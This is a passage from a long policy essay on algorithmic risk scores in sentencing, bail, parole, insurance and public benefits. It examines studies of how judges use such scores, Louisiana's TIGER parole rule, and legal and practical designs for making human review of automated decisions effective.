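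In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores at sentencing as long as written warnings accompany the score and it is not the deciding factor. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

The warnings alone do not amount to review. They describe the tool in general, so a defendant's file contains the same text whether the score is right or badly wrong. They contain no figures, although the state cited a guide for courts in which studies put COMPAS's predictive accuracy between 0.50 (pure chance) and 0.73. A judge would learn more from that range than from a statement that some studies have "raised questions".

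One warning refers to possible bias. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Researchers then showed that an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards of fairness when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ.

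Justice Shirley Abrahamson came closer to requiring review. In a separate opinion, she wrote that a judge who considers a risk score must set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. Unlike receiving a warning, explaining what a score added to the evidence requires the judge to think about it, and an appeal court can then examine the explanation.

Appeals are a weak check on how judges use scores. Wisconsin's courts overturn a sentence only if the judge misused the discretion the law allows. A defendant who claims that the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. That will be very difficult if the judge says, as Loomis's did, that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The judge may be honest in saying so, but people are not good at knowing what they would have decided without a number they have already seen.

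### What judges do with scores

Since the Wisconsin case, which concerned one judge, economists and statisticians have measured how risk scores affect judges' decisions across large numbers of cases. They have mostly found smaller effects than either supporters or critics expected.

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when making bail decisions. Judges were supposed to release defendants rated low or moderate risk without money bail, unless they gave a reason for not doing so. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, followed more than a million criminal cases from before and after the requirement took effect. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new arrests before trial increased.

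Judges in Kentucky rejected the recommended release in most cases, so they were not simply following the scores. But Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that they were more likely to reject the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate score. The discretion that lets judges correct the tool's errors also lets them treat similar people differently.

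Virginia, which had abolished parole in the 1990s, used risk scores to find the 25% of nonviolent offenders who could most safely avoid prison. From 2002, judges across the state received a score when they sentenced nonviolent offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. They also compared people just above and below the cutoff for a recommendation. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but neither total imprisonment nor reoffending clearly fell.

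Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a person's score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who sentences a 19-year-old leniently despite a high score may fully agree with the prediction, so an agency that counted the sentence as evidence of a prediction error would actually be recording a disagreement about punishment.

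It can be hard to isolate the effect of a risk score in studies like these because, as Liu and colleagues point out, states often introduce scores along with wider bail reforms. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after its reform, for example, but the state had also nearly abolished cash bail.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 first arrests. Giving judges the score made little overall difference to their decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were some signs that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky, but differences between small groups can easily arise by chance.

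These results show that judges do not automatically follow the scores, so the automation bias that experiments found among doctors is not the main problem in these courts. But if scores barely change what judges do, a county gets little benefit from the money and staff time it spends on them.

### Whether scores beat judges

Supporters can reply that the problem lies with the judges, and that if the scores are better than human judgement, courts would gain by following them more closely. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed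 court.

The researchers estimated that a policy based on the model could reduce missed hearings by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed hearings. Even a fraction of the second reduction would keep thousands of people out of jail.

Nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have come to court if released. Suppose a judge jails a man with a low score because his sister testifies that he has bought a bus ticket to another state. The data record only the low score and the jailing. A researcher who assumes he would have behaved like released people with the same score will conclude that the judge made a mistake.

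Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and count the ten with the highest model scores as jailed. That leaves 80 people, the same number as the strict judge released, and the court knows whether each of them missed a hearing. If fewer of them did than the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge.

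This is a convincing test of whether a model can choose which extra people to jail. It is less informative about whom to release, because even the most lenient judges jail some people, and the researchers have to make assumptions about those people. The evidence for the estimate of 41.9% fewer people in jail is therefore weaker than the evidence for the result about missed hearings. The estimate also depends on judges following the model, which judges in Kentucky did not do.

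Wang and colleagues object that a correct prediction can still lead to a poor decision, and this applies to bail too. If a defendant is likely to miss court because he tends to forget dates, a text message reminder may be enough to get him there. Jailing him would ensure that he attends, but he may lose his job as a result.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. When judges overrode the recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random.

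The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence suggests they made better use of information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to dramatic facts about a case. Barring all judges from overriding the algorithm would improve most judges' decisions, but the court would lose the better decisions of its best judges. A court could instead measure each judge's overrides and give them feedback, although it would need many cases per judge to do this reliably.

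The most recent evidence favours the judges. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues returned to the Dane County trial to study how often judges wrongly imposed cash bail or wrongly released someone without it. Because cases were randomly assigned to come with a score or not, the two groups of defendants should contain similar shares of people who would have got into trouble if released. The researchers could therefore compare the judges' error rates with and without the score, even though they couldn't observe every outcome. The score did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and replacing the judges with either the score or a large language model would have made the decisions worse.

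These findings can all be true, because a tool can do better than most judges in one court and worse than a few good ones in another. The New York researchers built a detailed statistical model for one city, while the Dane County judges received a nine-item score that many jurisdictions use. Someone who wants to replace judges with a particular score therefore needs evidence about that score and those judges, which the New York study doesn't provide for the whole country.

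### Louisiana removes the board's discretion

Louisiana went furthest in letting a risk score control the decision. Its TIGER tool (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) grew out of a 2014 federal programme to reduce prison populations. Officials and researchers at Louisiana State University developed the tool with a $1.75 million grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that its purpose was to find the people most likely to reoffend and "flood them with services" such as counselling and job training.

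The prison system began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018, and they sometimes helped people get out. Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years partly because TIGER rated him low risk, according to LSU.

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which took effect in August 2024, made a low-risk score a condition of any parole under the rules it amended, and required a unanimous vote. Before then, parole normally required all three votes on a panel, but two were enough if the prisoner met a list of conditions, one of which was a low-risk score. A separate law, described in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), ended parole for nearly all offences committed from August 2024 on, so the score matters mainly for people who were already in prison.

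Calvin Alexander was one of them. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, the prison told him that TIGER had rated him a moderate risk and that he was no longer eligible for parole. Past parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and Alexander had violated his parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

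Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score and a similar record when he came before the board in 2021. His warden praised his work to overcome addiction. Board member Alvin Roche' asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said he thought it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, worked full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

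One success doesn't show that the board usually made good choices, and reporters naturally look for cases like Allen's. But the comparison does show what the new law removed by denying Alexander a hearing. At a hearing, someone could have asked Roche's question, and the board could have looked at Alexander and considered how likely a nearly blind man in a wheelchair was to reoffend, much as the Arkansas nurse could see that a formula had given her patient too little care.

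Prisoners also can do little to improve their score. It relies mostly on facts such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and does not count rehabilitation in prison. PATTERN at least gives federal prisoners credit for completing programmes.

### The case for the law

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, argued that hopeless applications were taking up the board's time and delaying the cases of prisoners who most deserved release. He said he wanted to make the system "run more efficiently and effectively". His argument resembles vendors' promises to save staff time. The board's own figures do not show a growing burden, since the number of cases it heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

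Even if there was a backlog, hearings are cheap compared with prison. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) puts the cost of holding someone in a state prison at about $37,000 a year and the cost of parole supervision at about $2,200. Suppose a hearing costs $1,000 in staff time. Hearings would pay for themselves if one in 35 led to someone's release a year earlier. The real saving per prisoner is smaller, because a prison with one fewer prisoner still needs the same guards, and this estimate leaves out the harm if the person commits another crime. But the state could save far more by improving the board's decisions than by holding fewer hearings.

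A stronger defence is that a fixed rule treats people consistently. Some board members already refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score, so a prisoner's chances depended on who sat on the panel. Research such as Angelova and colleagues' study also gives a state good reason to doubt that its officials improve on an algorithm when they override it. But that research supports following a score only if the score has proved better than the board. The law requires a "validated" instrument, and a tool can predict reoffending fairly well but still choose parolees no better than people who have read the file and questioned the prisoner.

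Governor Jeff Landry, who pushed for the law, said that people who left prison early came back "again and again", but state figures show that 22.2% of people released on parole returned to prison over five years, compared with 40.3% of those released at the end of their sentences. The difference doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, because the board chose people it considered safe. But it suggests that when the board had discretion, it could judge reasonably well who was likely to return.

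Verite News counted 185 people paroled in Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about half to about a quarter. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles.

TIGER is responsible for only part of this. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. But the law also requires three years without a serious disciplinary offence, up from one, and Landry has appointed five of the seven board members. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says earlier reforms had already released many of the easier cases. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), people convicted of violent offences made up more than 55% of prisoners in 2025, up from about 43% in 2012.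 The number of people paroled recovered a little, from 71 in 2024 to 114 in 2025.

### Removed discretion and deferential discretion

The Wisconsin and Louisiana systems fail in different ways. A Wisconsin judge can reject a COMPAS score, but when the judge agrees with it, nobody can tell how much it influenced the sentence. In Louisiana, the score's effect is plain because the prison sends the prisoner a letter, reporters can count the cancelled hearings, and no official can claim to have reached the same conclusion independently. The legislators who passed the law are responsible, and voters can remove them. Louisiana's system is worse for the prisoner, though, because even a deferential judge may notice that something is wrong.

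In Louisiana, a single parole board member can block the release of a prisoner with a low risk score, but even the full board can't release one with a moderate score. Tyrone Charles had served three decades of a 50-year sentence for armed robbery when he appeared before the board in July 2025. He must have had a low score, or he couldn't have had a hearing. Two of the three panel members voted to release him, but the third refused, so he stayed in prison. Under the old rules, two votes would probably have been enough. Humata's software for insurance requests works the opposite way, since it can approve care but leaves every refusal to a clinician.

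This design makes sense if releasing a dangerous person is much worse than imprisoning a safe one, as the law's supporters evidently believe. But the score can't distinguish among people who share it. If 40 of 100 people with the same score would reoffend, the rule holds all 100, including the 60 who would not.

Critics have also questioned whether the law is constitutional. The US Constitution forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that tying parole to a score prisoners can't lower appears to do that. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled that a change to parole rules breaks this ban if it creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. Louisiana can argue that parole was never guaranteed. Its prisoners can't test the question in an ordinary appeal,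 because state law lets them appeal a parole board decision only if the board revoked their parole without a hearing.

The legislature has so far responded by funding prisons. In June 2026 it approved a corrections budget of $816.8 million for the next fiscal year (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*). James Austin, a corrections expert, predicts that the state's recent changes will nearly double its prison population in six years, from about 28,000 to 55,800. The prison population grew by about 1,700 in Landry's first two years, far below that pace, but the end of parole for new offences will have most of its effect later.

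Some of the work that the law took away from the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole is coming back in other forms. The board expects more prisoners to apply to have the governor shorten their sentences, which first requires a public hearing and four favourable votes from the pardon board. It has also begun to review people whose scores bar them from parole but who will soon leave prison with time off for good behaviour. Staff study each person's risks and needs to decide on conditions of supervision, but they can't change the person's eligibility for release.

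## Legal duties to keep a human reviewer, and ways to make the review work

Most lawmakers who regulate predictive tools try to keep a person involved, although Louisiana's legislators took a decision away from people. Some exempt a tool from other obligations if a person makes the final decision, while others require the buyer to have a person review the case. An exemption gives a company a reason to add a reviewer but no reason to care what the reviewer does. A duty to review can achieve more, provided the law describes the review well enough for a regulator to tell whether it took place.

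### Exemptions for tools that a person oversees

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports a health professional's decisions. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software has to meet four conditions:

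- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports the professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that vendors explain in plain language which inputs the software needs, how it works, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also flag missing or corrupted patient data. The advice covers proprietary products too, so a doctor using exempt software should know far more about it than a judge knows about a COMPAS score.

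The FDA also does not consider software for time-critical decisions reviewable, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation, and it adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems can therefore avoid regulation, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot. A sepsis alert that gives a few hours' warning looks much more like the 24-hour tool. However, the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not defined "time critical".

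The exemption depends on what the vendor intends and provides, not on what happens in the hospital. A hospital could buy exempt software, cut its staff and leave each doctor 30 seconds per recommendation, and the software would still be exempt under the guidance. The FDA mentions that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but it does not ask for evidence that clinicians catch errors. The experiment with X-ray heatmaps suggests that many will miss errors even when the heatmap shows that the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

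In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human reconsider the decision.

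Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 loans a month. If no person is involved, the lender needs one of the exceptions and has to provide a person for applicants who object. If an employee spends three seconds confirming each refusal, the lender can claim that Article 22 does not apply, and the confirmations take only about eight hours a month. Green warns that the wording may encourage this. European and British regulators say in guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, but they have to find out how the employee works before they can act on it.

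In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency kept the details secret and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. Without the ruling, the applicant would have had no protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the lender's decision, and the lender could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score.

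This makes the usual defence risky for vendors in the EU. The more heavily buyers rely on a score, the stronger the argument that the vendor has made the decision. But the court did not say how much reliance is too much. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so a lender whose staff approve a few low-scoring applicants each month could argue that its case is different.

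A right to human review after the decision is not enough protection either. Twelve of the laws Green surveyed include this right, but he objects that people have to ask for the review after they have been harmed, and that many will not know how. Medicare Advantage patients have a well-established right of appeal, but they or their doctors appealed only 18% of the nursing-home refusals in the inspector general's review.

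### Laws that require a reviewer

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances. Before an insurer refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other professional with expertise "appropriate for the service at issue" must review the decision, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. CMS told insurers in February 2024 that they could use software to predict a patient's length of stay but could not stop paying based on that prediction alone.

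Cases that KFF Health News reported before the rules took effect show how little a patient may learn about the reviewer. Judith Sullivan, 76, was recovering from major surgery in a Connecticut nursing home when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. She could walk only a few feet, and only with help. Ken Drost, 87, was recovering from hip surgery in Wisconsin when his insurer wanted to stop paying after 16 days, the length of stay naviHealth had predicted. Their notices came from different insurers but had some identical text. Both stated that a medical director had reviewed the case, without giving the director's name or specialty, and neither mentioned the conditions that made it hard for the patient to go home.

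Drost's insurer agreed to pay just before his third appeal. Sullivan lost all three of her appeals, the last before an independent judge, so the refusal may have been correct under Medicare's criteria. But neither patient could tell from the notice whether the reviewer had the right expertise.

CMS promised audits and said it could fine insurers or suspend enrolment in their plans. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy was concerned that the rules named no specific penalties. UnitedHealthcare called its existing practices "consistent" with the new rules, and if that was true, the rules required it to change little. The duty to use a qualified reviewer did not prevent the refusals that the inspector general studied, which insurers issued five months after the rules took effect. Insurers reversed 95% of the ones that were appealed.

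California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Insurers must also let state regulators inspect the software. The ban on delay is useful because waiting can harm a patient even when no one has formally denied care.

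Other states have followed. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such a refusal, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each one personally and use independent judgement. Colorado's legislature passed HB 26-1139, a bill on human review of AI insurance decisions, but the governor had not yet signed it when Kiowa County Press (2026) reported on the session. Such state laws generally cannot help Medicare Advantage patients, because federal Medicare law overrides them, as it did most of the claims against UnitedHealth.

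### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, says in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

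The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the decision. Adding a nominal reviewer therefore does not exempt a company. The law defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has the authority to change the decision, is trained for the task, considers the relevant primary evidence available, knows the main factors behind the output, and does "not default to the system output". Toronto's beach staff did not meet this definition, because their department had told them that the forecast superseded the laboratory test.

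The right to such a review is much weaker than the definition suggests. A person can ask for one only after an adverse decision, and the company has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company could argue that a review is not reasonable if it costs the company more than it saves, even if it would prevent a larger loss to the person. People can have incorrect data about themselves corrected, but the law does not require companies to correct predictions or scores.

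The law also has gaps. It covers jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits, but not bail, sentencing or parole. It excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a system like Michigan's. It also exempts tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer, although a summary that omits a crucial note can mislead the reviewer as badly as a wrong score. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by EPIC, a privacy group unrelated to the software company, criticises the many exempt industries. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have a right to correct violations.

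The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a company to tell the person affected what part the software and any human reviewer played. For example, if a landlord demanded a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100, the tenant would learn the score and the data behind it. The reviewer would also have to be independent where feasible, according to the law firm Seyfarth, which describes the result as "a staffed, documented process". The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing on the draft for 26 October 2026.

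Colorado's SB 189 voids contract clauses that protect a vendor or buyer from liability for its own discriminatory use of these tools, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026). A vendor whose tool discriminates may find it harder to pass the whole cost to the buyer. The provision does not cover ordinary errors, such as a wrong prediction that affects everyone equally.

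### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the buyer to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

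These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, so no regulator has enforced them yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Rule | Reviewer's qualification | What the reviewer must do or be able to do | Records | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
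| Medicare Advantage, since 2024 | Health professional with relevant expertise | Review each refusal of care as unnecessary | No special record of how the tool influenced the decision | CMS audits, with possible fines or suspended enrolment |
| California SB 1120, since 2025 | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Consider the doctor's recommendation and patient's history | Software open to inspection | State regulators |
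| Colorado SB 26-189, from 2027 | Trained for the review | Consider primary evidence; change the decision if necessary | Compliance records for three years | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Competent and trained | Understand the system's limits; reject or reverse its output | System logs for at least six months | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

None of the four sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. That is understandable, since a review may take anywhere from two minutes to two hours, depending on how difficult the request is. But a regulator could require companies to record how long each review took and how many cases each reviewer handled. Records of this kind at Cigna exposed refusals that took an average of 1.2 seconds each.

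The rules also focus on the reviewer's power to intervene. Passi and Singh argue that people supervising AI agents can intervene usefully only if they already understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. They write that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. The same applies to an override button. None of the four rules requires a company to measure how many of a tool's errors its reviewers catch.

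### Automatic approvals and human refusals

Companies can organise review in ways that these laws allow but mostly do not require. In one design, the software can approve requests but not refuse them, and a person reviews every request it does not approve. Humata advertises this design for prior authorization, and California's law allows it.

The agency in the earlier example used to spend 50,000 hours a year on 100,000 cases. If software approves 80,000 of them, staff can still spend 30 minutes on each of the other 20,000, for a total of 10,000 hours. This saves 80% of the agency's staff time, and everyone who might be denied gets a full review.

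Letting software approve cases while people make every refusal is the most promising way to combine automation with review, but the evidence for it in insurance comes mainly from the companies that sell it. People can still refuse wrongly. At naviHealth, coordinators can only approve care and a doctor makes every refusal, yet insurers reversed 97% of the refusals that patients appealed. A reviewer who knows that the software has already approved the easy cases may also become suspicious of the rest.

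Wrong approvals also need checking, since nobody will appeal them. Reviewing a random 1% of the automatic approvals would take another 400 hours. The design does not suit decisions in which either answer can do serious harm. If a child-welfare office let software close some reports automatically and sent only the rest to staff, nobody would review the case of a child the software had wrongly rated as safe.

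### Sending uncertain cases to people

A buyer can instead let software decide the cases it is most confident about and send the doubtful ones to staff, whatever the likely outcome. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a related method, with a risk score determining whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. This saved a lot of reading time without a measured loss of safety, and a person still looked at every image. COMPOSER similarly gives no score for patients whose data look unlike its training data.

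Software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Suppose again that the fifth of cases sent to staff contains 3,000 of the tool's 5,000 errors. The other 2,000 are among the 80,000 cases that staff don't review, an error rate of 2.5%.

The agency could review a random 1,600 of those confident cases, which would take 800 hours. At the expected error rate, the sample would contain about 40 errors, and reviewers who catch 80% of errors would find about 32. If they found 100, the agency would know the software was overconfident. Without the sample, a fault like the one in Allegheny County could go unnoticed for months, because the software might assign high confidence to the affected scores.

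### Judging before seeing the score

Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the model's, then either keep their decision or change it, with a reason. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved how people worked with algorithms, though he thinks it needs further testing. Deciding first also keeps people in practice, which may slow the loss of skill that the Polish colonoscopy study suggested.

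If reviewers record a decision before they see the score, others can better tell whether they later agreed with the score or deferred to it. This works even if the first decision is wrong. The judge in Loomis said the COMPAS score made no difference to his sentence, and others could have checked that claim if he had written down the sentence he planned to impose before seeing the score.

But the design saves no staff time. Each case still needs a full 30-minute decision, plus a few minutes to compare it with the score, so the agency would spend more than its original 50,000 hours. A buyer may accept the extra hours to get better decisions, but not if it bought the tool to cut staff.

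A smaller version uses a random sample of 2,000 cases a year and takes about 1,000 hours. Suppose staff initially disagree with the model in 300 of these cases and switch to its answer in 240. If later checks show that the model was right in 120 of the 240, staff are giving up correct judgements as often as incorrect ones. The agency would then have good reason to retrain them or stop showing them the score.

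### Planted errors and published override rates

Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A buyer could test its reviewers similarly by giving them cases with scores it knows to be wrong, and withdrawing those cases before anyone acts on them. Allegheny County's software fault gave reviewers wrong scores by accident, and it produced some of the best evidence on human review.

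If reviewers reject 60 of 100 planted errors, their true rejection rate for such errors is probably between 50% and 70%. At 30 minutes each, those reviews would take 50 hours, plus the time to prepare the cases. Testing ten reviewers individually to the same precision would take 500 hours, or 5% of the 10,000 hours the agency now spends on review.

The test also shows why an override rate is not enough on its own. Suppose two offices each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong:

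| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 30 of 50 | 2 or 3 of 50 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 19 of 950 | 47 or 48 of 950 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 5% |
| Errors after review | 39 | 95 |

Both offices would publish an override rate of about 5%, but Office A reduces the tool's errors from 50 to 39, while Office B nearly doubles them. A regulator that asked only for override rates would not see the difference. Green suggests also using these records to check whether staff, like judges in Kentucky, override scores differently for people of different races.

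Planted errors work best for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as an arrest record that belongs to someone else. They are harder to design for forecasts. If a person with a low risk score is later arrested, the score was not necessarily wrong, since some low-risk people do get arrested. In hospitals, planting errors is also an ethical problem, because a fake alert could take a nurse away from a sick patient. A hospital would have to use past cases in a training session, where staff know they are being tested and are probably more careful.

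### Targets tied to the model's output

A buyer that judges reviewers on how closely they follow the model can undo the benefit of giving them plenty of time and formal authority. naviHealth's documents set a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the software's projection, though the company denies that the target applied to individuals. A ban on such targets would prohibit managers from basing pay, discipline or performance reviews on agreement with the model's output. It could also require the same paperwork whether reviewers accept or reject a score.

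The ban would take almost no staff time, but it could be expensive for an insurer whose savings depend on ending care near the predicted date, which gives that insurer a reason to resist it. None of the four rules in the table expressly forbids these targets. Colorado's requirement that a reviewer "not default to the system output" comes closest, because a company would struggle to explain how a reviewer could meet both that requirement and a 1% target.

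Nobody appears to have measured how much a ban on targets would change reviewers' decisions, and managers can apply pressure without writing down a target. But regulators could enforce a ban on written targets fairly easily. The Minnesota court has already ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about pay and discipline, and an auditor could ask for the same documents without waiting for a lawsuit.

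### Green's institutional oversight

All these designs assume that the agency has already decided to use the tool. Green would require a government agency to write a report justifying an algorithm before adopting it for an important decision. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved the report.

The report would first have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate at all. Green would forbid some uses, including facial recognition by police, however accurate the software was. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide without the algorithm if the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is not trustworthy. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, software should make most of the decision, and too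 much human involvement could make the results worse. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

Michigan's fraud software would have failed this test. Establishing fraud takes judgement because it depends on what a person intended, and averaging wages over a quarter was an unreliable way to detect it.

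The agency would then have to show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap experiments on members of the public, then running them with the professionals who will use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond, because their behaviour can change, as it did when Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits. If the agency had no evidence that review worked, it could not later blame the reviewers for failing at it.

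For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. Federal agencies could use the process they already follow for new regulations, publishing a proposal and responding to comments. A procedure like this might have exposed the coding errors in Arkansas's home-care formula before people lost their carers, since Legal Aid lawyers found the errors once they could examine the system.

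The EU AI Act will require public bodies, and some lenders and insurers, to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights and describe their plans for human oversight before they first use the system. They will not have to show that the oversight works. Colorado's new law, by contrast, drops the risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments that the old one required.

### The cost of waiting

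The strongest objection to Green's proposal is that delay also harms people. Judges, nurses and caseworkers make mistakes, and they don't have to prove their accuracy before they start work. If a tool would reduce an agency's error rate from 5% to 3%, each year of testing and public debate means 2,000 more wrong decisions per 100,000 people. Approval by an elected body can also depend more on politics than on evidence, and a small county may not be able to afford experiments.

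But a tool can also make things worse. Suppose a bad tool would raise the error rate to 8%, adding 3,000 wrong decisions a year, and the agency does not know whether its tool is good or bad. Over one year, adopting the tool immediately leads to fewer wrong decisions on average than waiting only if the tool has more than a 60% chance of being good. The longer-term risk is greater, because an agency that never tests a bad tool may keep it for many years.

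Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still try other reforms, such as text reminders for defendants who forget their court dates. This is a good answer when a cheap alternative exists. It is less convincing for sepsis, because hospitals have been looking for better warning signs for years and the alternative may be an older alert that raises more false alarms.

Agencies can also test a tool in less than a year while still using it in some cases. Dane County's courts and the MetroHealth hospitals each ran a randomised trial of a tool while they were using it. An agency that used a tool in a random half of its cases would need about 3,000 cases to have a good chance of detecting a fall in errors from 5% to 3%. If it handled 100,000 cases a year, it would reach that number in less than two weeks. Experts would then re-examine those cases without knowing which ones involved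 the tool, which would take about 1,500 hours at 30 minutes per case.

That works for decisions that experts can check soon afterwards, such as whether a patient still qualifies for nursing care, but not for parole, where it takes years to see who reoffends and nobody can observe what prisoners denied parole would have done if released. A parole board could instead test a score on people it released in the past, then calculate it for new cases without showing it to the members until enough results had come in. The test would delay use of the tool, but prisoners would still get their hearings in the meantime.
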